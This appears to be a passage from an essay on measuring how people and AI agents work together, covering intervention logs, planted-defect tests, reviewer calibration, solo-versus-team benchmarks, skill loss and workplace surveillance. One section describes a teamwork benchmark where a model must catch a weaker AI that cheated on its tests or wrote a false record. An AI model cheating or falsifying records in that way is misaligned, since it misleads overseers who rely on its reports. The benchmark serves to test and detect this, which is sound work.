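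One person's use of AI may also take up other people's time. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' spending on AI, asked engineers how much time their own tools had saved or lost them, so the answers leave out time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material. Of the 67 answers about lost time, 49 percent mentioned wrong or low-quality output and 18 percent mentioned checking it.

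A team can improve its figure by passing review to another department, approving work unread, or splitting one task into five. Tracking a sample of tasks from the first request to the last correction, no matter who does the work, would prevent teams from improving the figure by passing review elsewhere. It wouldn't prevent them from approving work unread, so defects also need to be counted.

### Why people step in

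An intervention occurs when a person stops, corrects, redirects or takes over from an agent. The number of interventions is hard to interpret alone, because five might mean a bad agent, a vague request or a careful supervisor. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) recommends also recording the type of correction and whether the person accepted the result or rolled it back.

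The list of reasons can be short. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers supervising coding agents had to keep the agent to their intent, enforce quality beyond finishing the task, and keep up their own understanding of the work. Adding two ordinary causes of delay gives a usable form:

| Reason for stepping in | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the aim | It rewrites a file it was only meant to read | Clearer instructions, or an agent that asks |
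| The result works but isn't good enough | It copies code that already exists elsewhere | Written quality standards |
| The person needs to understand something | They ask why a setting changed | Often none |
| A tool failed | A login expired | Repair the tool |
| The person changed their mind | They now want a different report | None |

A company that tried to eliminate interventions would eliminate the third kind as well, and its reviewers would understand less of what they approved.

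Such a form could have helped TRW's managers in the dispute over the override, since a dial set to 80 percent might have meant a hard casting or a slow day. But operators who wanted a slow day could have written "hard casting" every time. People also pick whichever option is quickest. In *Classifying Nursing Work*, Bowker, Star and Spasser describe a computerized list of nursing tasks whose designers suspected that nurses sometimes chose from the options on the screen instead of searching for the right one. It helps to include a space for a written answer and to have a colleague independently sort a few of the same interventions. If the two often disagree about the reason, the totals aren't very reliable.

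### Planting defects

In a seeded-defect test, someone plants faults in work awaiting review and counts how many the reviewer catches. The tester has to keep a list of the faults and remove any that remain before the work is released. This is the most direct way to find out whether a reviewer could catch a fault, rather than just whether the reviewer was present.

A test of reviewers needs sound work as well as defective work, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every defect. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) used 65 planted defects, such as a flipped sign or a confusion of degrees with radians, and 69 harmless changes. The pipeline's checks stopped 64 of the defects. Among the AI models tried as reviewers, the three GPT models caught the most defects but also wrongly rejected the most harmless changes.

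The designers also looked at why the pipeline's reviewer, which they call the co-lead, rejected defects. It rejected 46 of them and named the planted fault in 44 cases. A simple tally would also count the other two rejections as successes, although the reviewer had objected to something else.

The result depends heavily on which faults the tester chooses, so a manager could get a good score by planting only easy ones. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude reviewed code containing five textbook bugs, such as a mishandled leap year, and caught all of them every time. For bugs that required knowledge of a particular business to recognize, detection ranged from 0 to 100 percent. One function used the wrong method to interpolate a rate. In all five reviews of it, Claude objected to a sorting assumption instead and declared the code correct.

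If the planted defects are about as hard to find as the real ones, they can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted defects, or 75 percent, and 30 real ones. There were probably about 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 real defects, so about 10 remain. The estimate is rough, since even a reviewer who catches 18 of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent.

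### Finding the ones that escaped

Escaped defects are faults that people find in work after it has been accepted. A company can count them per 100 accepted tasks over a fixed period, such as 90 days, and record how serious each one was. It has to trace each complaint or correction back to the original approval.

These are real faults, so nobody has to argue about whether they were realistic. But a low count may only mean that nobody looked. Managers can also lower the count by shortening the period or recording a complaint as a feature request. A second expert could audit a random sample of accepted work instead of waiting for complaints. If the expert reads 30 of the 100 results from each agent in the example, the chance of finding no defects is about 2 percent for Agent A and more than one in three for Agent B. A clean audit of that size therefore wouldn't show that Agent B's work was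 free of defects.

Counts of planted and escaped defects are most informative together. If reviewers catch 95 percent of the planted defects but customers still regularly report faults, the planted defects were probably too easy to find.

### Does the reviewer know when to worry?

A company can ask reviewers how likely it is that the work they have just approved is sound, then compare their answers with the results of planted tests and audits. If a reviewer is 90 percent sure of each of 20 approvals but only 12 (60 percent) are sound, the reviewer is badly overconfident.

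A company has to check whether a reviewer is less confident about bad work than about good work, as well as whether the reviewer's confidence is right on average. If 90 percent of an agent's work is good, a reviewer can be right on average by saying "90 percent" every time without opening a file.

Dissanayake and colleagues found confidence nearly useless in that respect, but asking participants to rate how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions, on a scale of 1 to 5, worked better. Ratings averaged 4.14 when participants caught a hidden defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The sixteen participants who caught one defect and missed another rated themselves an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught the defect. Finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough, which could explain part of this gap.

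The ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's usual rating. People who generally gave themselves high marks weren't more thorough than people who gave themselves low ones. A reviewer who reports having been less thorough than usual could therefore ask for a second look, but ranking reviewers by their ratings would be pointless and would soon lead everyone to write 5.

### The team against each partner alone

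A tester can find out what people and an AI each add by giving similar tasks to people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Comparing the team with people alone shows whether the AI helps them, while comparing it with whichever did better alone shows whether teamwork is worthwhile.

Comparing people who use a model with people who don't can lead to a different conclusion than also testing the model alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic score of 76 percent, against 74 percent for physicians without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. A hospital that tested only the physicians would conclude that the model could add little to what they knew. If it also tested GPT-4 alone, it would ask why physicians made so little use of what the model got right.

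*CentaurEval* (2025) reports all three results for programming tasks:

| Type of work | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 20.0% | 0.0% | 30.0% |
| Machine learning | 20.0% | 1.3% | 33.3% |
| Data science | 16.7% | 0.7% | 30.0% |

In software development, people took about 49 minutes alone and 43 minutes with AI. If those averages include failed attempts, each solved task took about 247 minutes of a person's time without AI and 143 with it, a much bigger saving than six minutes. But the designers calibrated the tasks so that AI alone would score close to zero, which guaranteed that people would be needed. The benchmark is good evidence that an AI can help with work it can't finish, but it doesn't measure how common such work is.

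Other benchmarks that include people lack one of the three arms: people alone, AI alone, or both together. For *AgentDS Technical Report*, Luo, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a ten-day data science competition with 29 teams and 17 challenges. They then entered three agents that worked without human help and placed 9th, 10th and 11th. Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together outperformed either alone. The top teams did beat the agents, but every team was free to use AI, so the competition did not measure people alone. The agents also had only ten minutes per challenge, while teams could make up to 100 submissions on each. The scoring, however, favored the agents, because a team scored zero on any challenge it skipped. This probably helps explain why the median team scored only 0.156 out of 1, against 0.382 to 0.510 for the agents.

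Labels can also obscure what a metric compares. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build and improve AI agents, compares its agent with a "human baseline" of two people per task who could use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, so it doesn't show how the agent compares with unaided people. The agent trailed the stronger of the two on most tasks, which suggests that a good person with an AI assistant still had an edge over an agent working alone.

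A tester who wants a flattering result can pick weak participants or rush the solo agent. Selection can also inflate a team's score by accident. *GIM* (2026) scored 195 people working with AI on the same scale as models working alone, and also reported a "top" group of the 15 people with the highest raw scores. Even if all 195 were equally skilled, the 15 highest scorers would look better than average because of luck. Choosing the group on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half would avoid this.

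### What people can still do without it

Skill kept is the change in people's unassisted scores after a period of AI use, minus the change among similar people who worked without AI. If the AI users' score falls from 80 to 74 while the others' rises from 80 to 84, the loss is 10 points, because the AI users dropped 6 points and also missed the 4 points the others gained from practice.

Several recent experiments have used versions of this measure:

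- In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which they could ask an AI for help. Those who had asked later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, against 3.86 for those who hadn't. But participants chose whether to ask, so the weaker ones may have asked more.
- In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants with AI did better on the first 12 problems. When the researchers took the AI away for the last three, these participants solved fewer than the control group and skipped more. More people had dropped out of the control group, which may have inflated the gap, and the researchers ran a second experiment to deal with that.
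- *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of them before their hospitals introduced AI and 22.4 percent afterward. Other things may have changed over that time.

These results justify measuring skill, but they don't show that the loss lasts. How people use AI also seems to matter. The same review cites a high-school mathematics experiment in which unrestricted AI lowered students' later scores, while an AI tutor designed to guide them largely avoided the harm.

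The relevant test for reviewers is whether they can find a planted defect without AI. It may not matter if they have forgotten how to write routine code. Reviewers could deliberately do worse on the first test to make their second result look better, and a company could make the second test easier. Using two equally difficult tests, and having half the reviewers take them in the opposite order, would keep the company from making the second test easier but wouldn't stop reviewers from holding back on the first.

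### Three tiers of testing

Running all of these tests on every new model would be very expensive. The three tiers Kulveit and colleagues propose, from solo tests to simulated partners to real people, would limit the cost. Suppose a developer has 20 candidate versions, and a solo test costs $500 a version, a simulated-partner test $5,000 and a trial with people $150,000. If all 20 take the solo test, five go on to the second tier and two to the third, the developer spends $335,000, compared with $3 million for testing all 20 with people.

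The saving depends on the early tiers keeping the version that works best with people. If the developer keeps only the top five solo scores, a version that is mediocre alone but excellent with a person will never be tested with people. It would be safer to use the solo test as a minimum standard and use other means to choose among the versions that pass.

The benchmark in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of the middle tier. It puts a model in a team with other AI models and a scripted teammate who causes trouble, for instance by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or withholding a key fact. The teammate speaks fixed lines, chosen according to what the model does, so every model faces much the same problem. To separate teamwork from ability, the benchmark scores a model only on tasks it can solve alone when given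 all the facts.

All 19 models scored 20.2 to 46.6 points lower when the teammate caused trouble. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest overall score at default settings, 76.6 out of 100. Models of nearly equal general ability differed by up to 11 points as teammates, so a solo score would have been an imperfect guide to how well a model works with a teammate.

One group of tasks resembles a reviewer's work. The model takes over from a weaker one that has cheated on its tests or written a false record, and it has to notice the problem, repair the work and tell the team. Gemini 4 Argon passed 98 percent of these tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 70 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 64 percent. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed only 45 percent of the tasks involving a teammate who became upset and withdrew.

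No people take part in the benchmark, and its scripted teammates don't get tired, so it can't measure how many minutes a model would save a person or whether that person would catch its mistakes.

For the third tier, Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with real problems from open-source software. Researchers would test four arrangements: a person alone, an AI alone, a person working with an AI in real time, and a person doing something else while the AI works. They would record the problems solved, the time taken, and how often people were right to accept or overrule the AI. They would also test people without AI before and after. This design would cover four of the seven measures, or five if researchers planted some defects. No benchmark discussed here has yet combined these measures with real participants.

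Some jobs need only some of these measures. Kulveit and colleagues would prioritize error detection and sustained attention when a person monitors an AI, and ease of revision when a person edits its draft.

### When recording judgment becomes surveillance

Several of these measures require a company to watch its staff more closely. The Amazon scanners that count gaps between items also began as records of work. Once a manager knows that the best reviewers intervene about eight times a day, the manager can make that number a quota, and reviewers will start interrupting agents that are doing fine.

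Sociologists and anthropologists studied this problem long before AI agents. In *Making work visible*, first published in 1995, Suchman (2016) treats descriptions of work as interpretations. On that view, a manager's log of interventions reflects someone's choice of what to count and their purpose in counting it, so it isn't a neutral record of what a reviewer did. Star and Strauss (1999) make a similar point in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*: "We always 'see' work through a selection of indicators". A new metric changes the selection, so it can expose some work while hiding other work more thoroughly.

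*A Web on the Wind* (Nardi, 1998) summarizes three ways Star and Strauss think work becomes invisible. People may overlook the worker, as with domestic servants. They may see the worker but treat the work as background, as with nurses. Or the work may be reduced to numbers that others manipulate. Better metrics could help people notice background work, but they could also make this last problem worse.

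Nursing shows why workers might accept that risk. Hospitals often included the cost of nursing in the price of a room, and some removed nurses' notes from patients' files and eventually destroyed the notes. To get nurses' work into the records, researchers in Iowa compiled the Nursing Interventions Classification, which originally defined 336 things nurses do, from giving pain medication to helping a patient cough. Bowker and colleagues explain that a hospital could use the same list to credit nurses for their work or to assign "unskilled" parts of it to cheaper staff.

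The classification's designers responded by naming each intervention without specifying the smaller steps within it, so nurses kept some freedom over how to do the work. This was a sensible compromise, although nurses at one test site still complained that learning the system made them feel like novices.

A record can't show what its categories leave out. Bowker and colleagues point out that you need records of something to prove that it's missing. Nardi describes how managers and researchers at the telephone company US West both overlooked operators' skill in helping callers who didn't know quite what to ask for. They had modeled a standard call, which left out the calls that didn't fit. Michael Muller and his colleagues then redesigned the partly automated system together with the operators. The new version did better than the first prototype on time per inquiry and on acceptance by customers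 and operators. So consulting the people who do the work can improve results even on the measures managers already care about.

### Limiting what the numbers can do

Sampling is the easiest safeguard. If a company audits 100 randomly chosen reviews out of 2,000, it can estimate its overall catch rate to within about 10 percentage points and leave the other 95 percent of the work alone. A small sample will miss rare disasters, but constant keystroke logging would miss most of them too.

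A company should also not collect data that don't help. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' eye movements with smart glasses and their heart and breathing rates with a watch, but neither set of measurements reliably distinguished people who fixed a hidden defect from those who missed it. On this evidence, an employer has no good reason to put such sensors on its reviewers, even if privacy rules allow it.

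Keeping the records out of decisions about pay, promotion and discipline removes much of the reason to game them. Someone other than the reviewers' manager could hold the data and report results only for groups. Group reporting works poorly in a team of three, where everyone can guess whose catch rate is low. The separation is also hard to maintain if a test shows that a reviewer misses nearly every dangerous fault, because the employer can't responsibly ignore that. The company and its staff could agree in advance that the first response is retraining and a second test, and that only the most serious risks justify moving someone to other work.

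Deleting all records about workers would go too far. The patients suing UnitedHealth needed records of how the company evaluated and disciplined its coordinators, because those records could show whether it had pressed the coordinators to follow a forecast. A fair rule might be to delete minute-by-minute logs of workers quickly but keep records of managers' targets and penalties much longer.

Some judgments are better recorded in words than in scores. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of people and agents working together in science, warns of "evaluative flattening" when AI takes part in judging research, and calls for evaluations that preserve disagreement. If one reviewer gives a paper 2 out of 10 because its central assumption is false, and another gives it 8 because the method is new, an average of 5 describes neither opinion, and an editor would learn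 more from two sentences giving the reviewers' reasons.

The same survey uses the term "articulation work" for the organizing that makes cooperation possible, such as assigning tasks, fitting the pieces together and fixing things when the plan fails. A company could try to count this work too, but the useful details differ from case to case. Instead of logging "intervention, reason 1", which wouldn't help a colleague, a reviewer might write, "I stopped the agent because this client always sends the March figures late", which a colleague could use next March.
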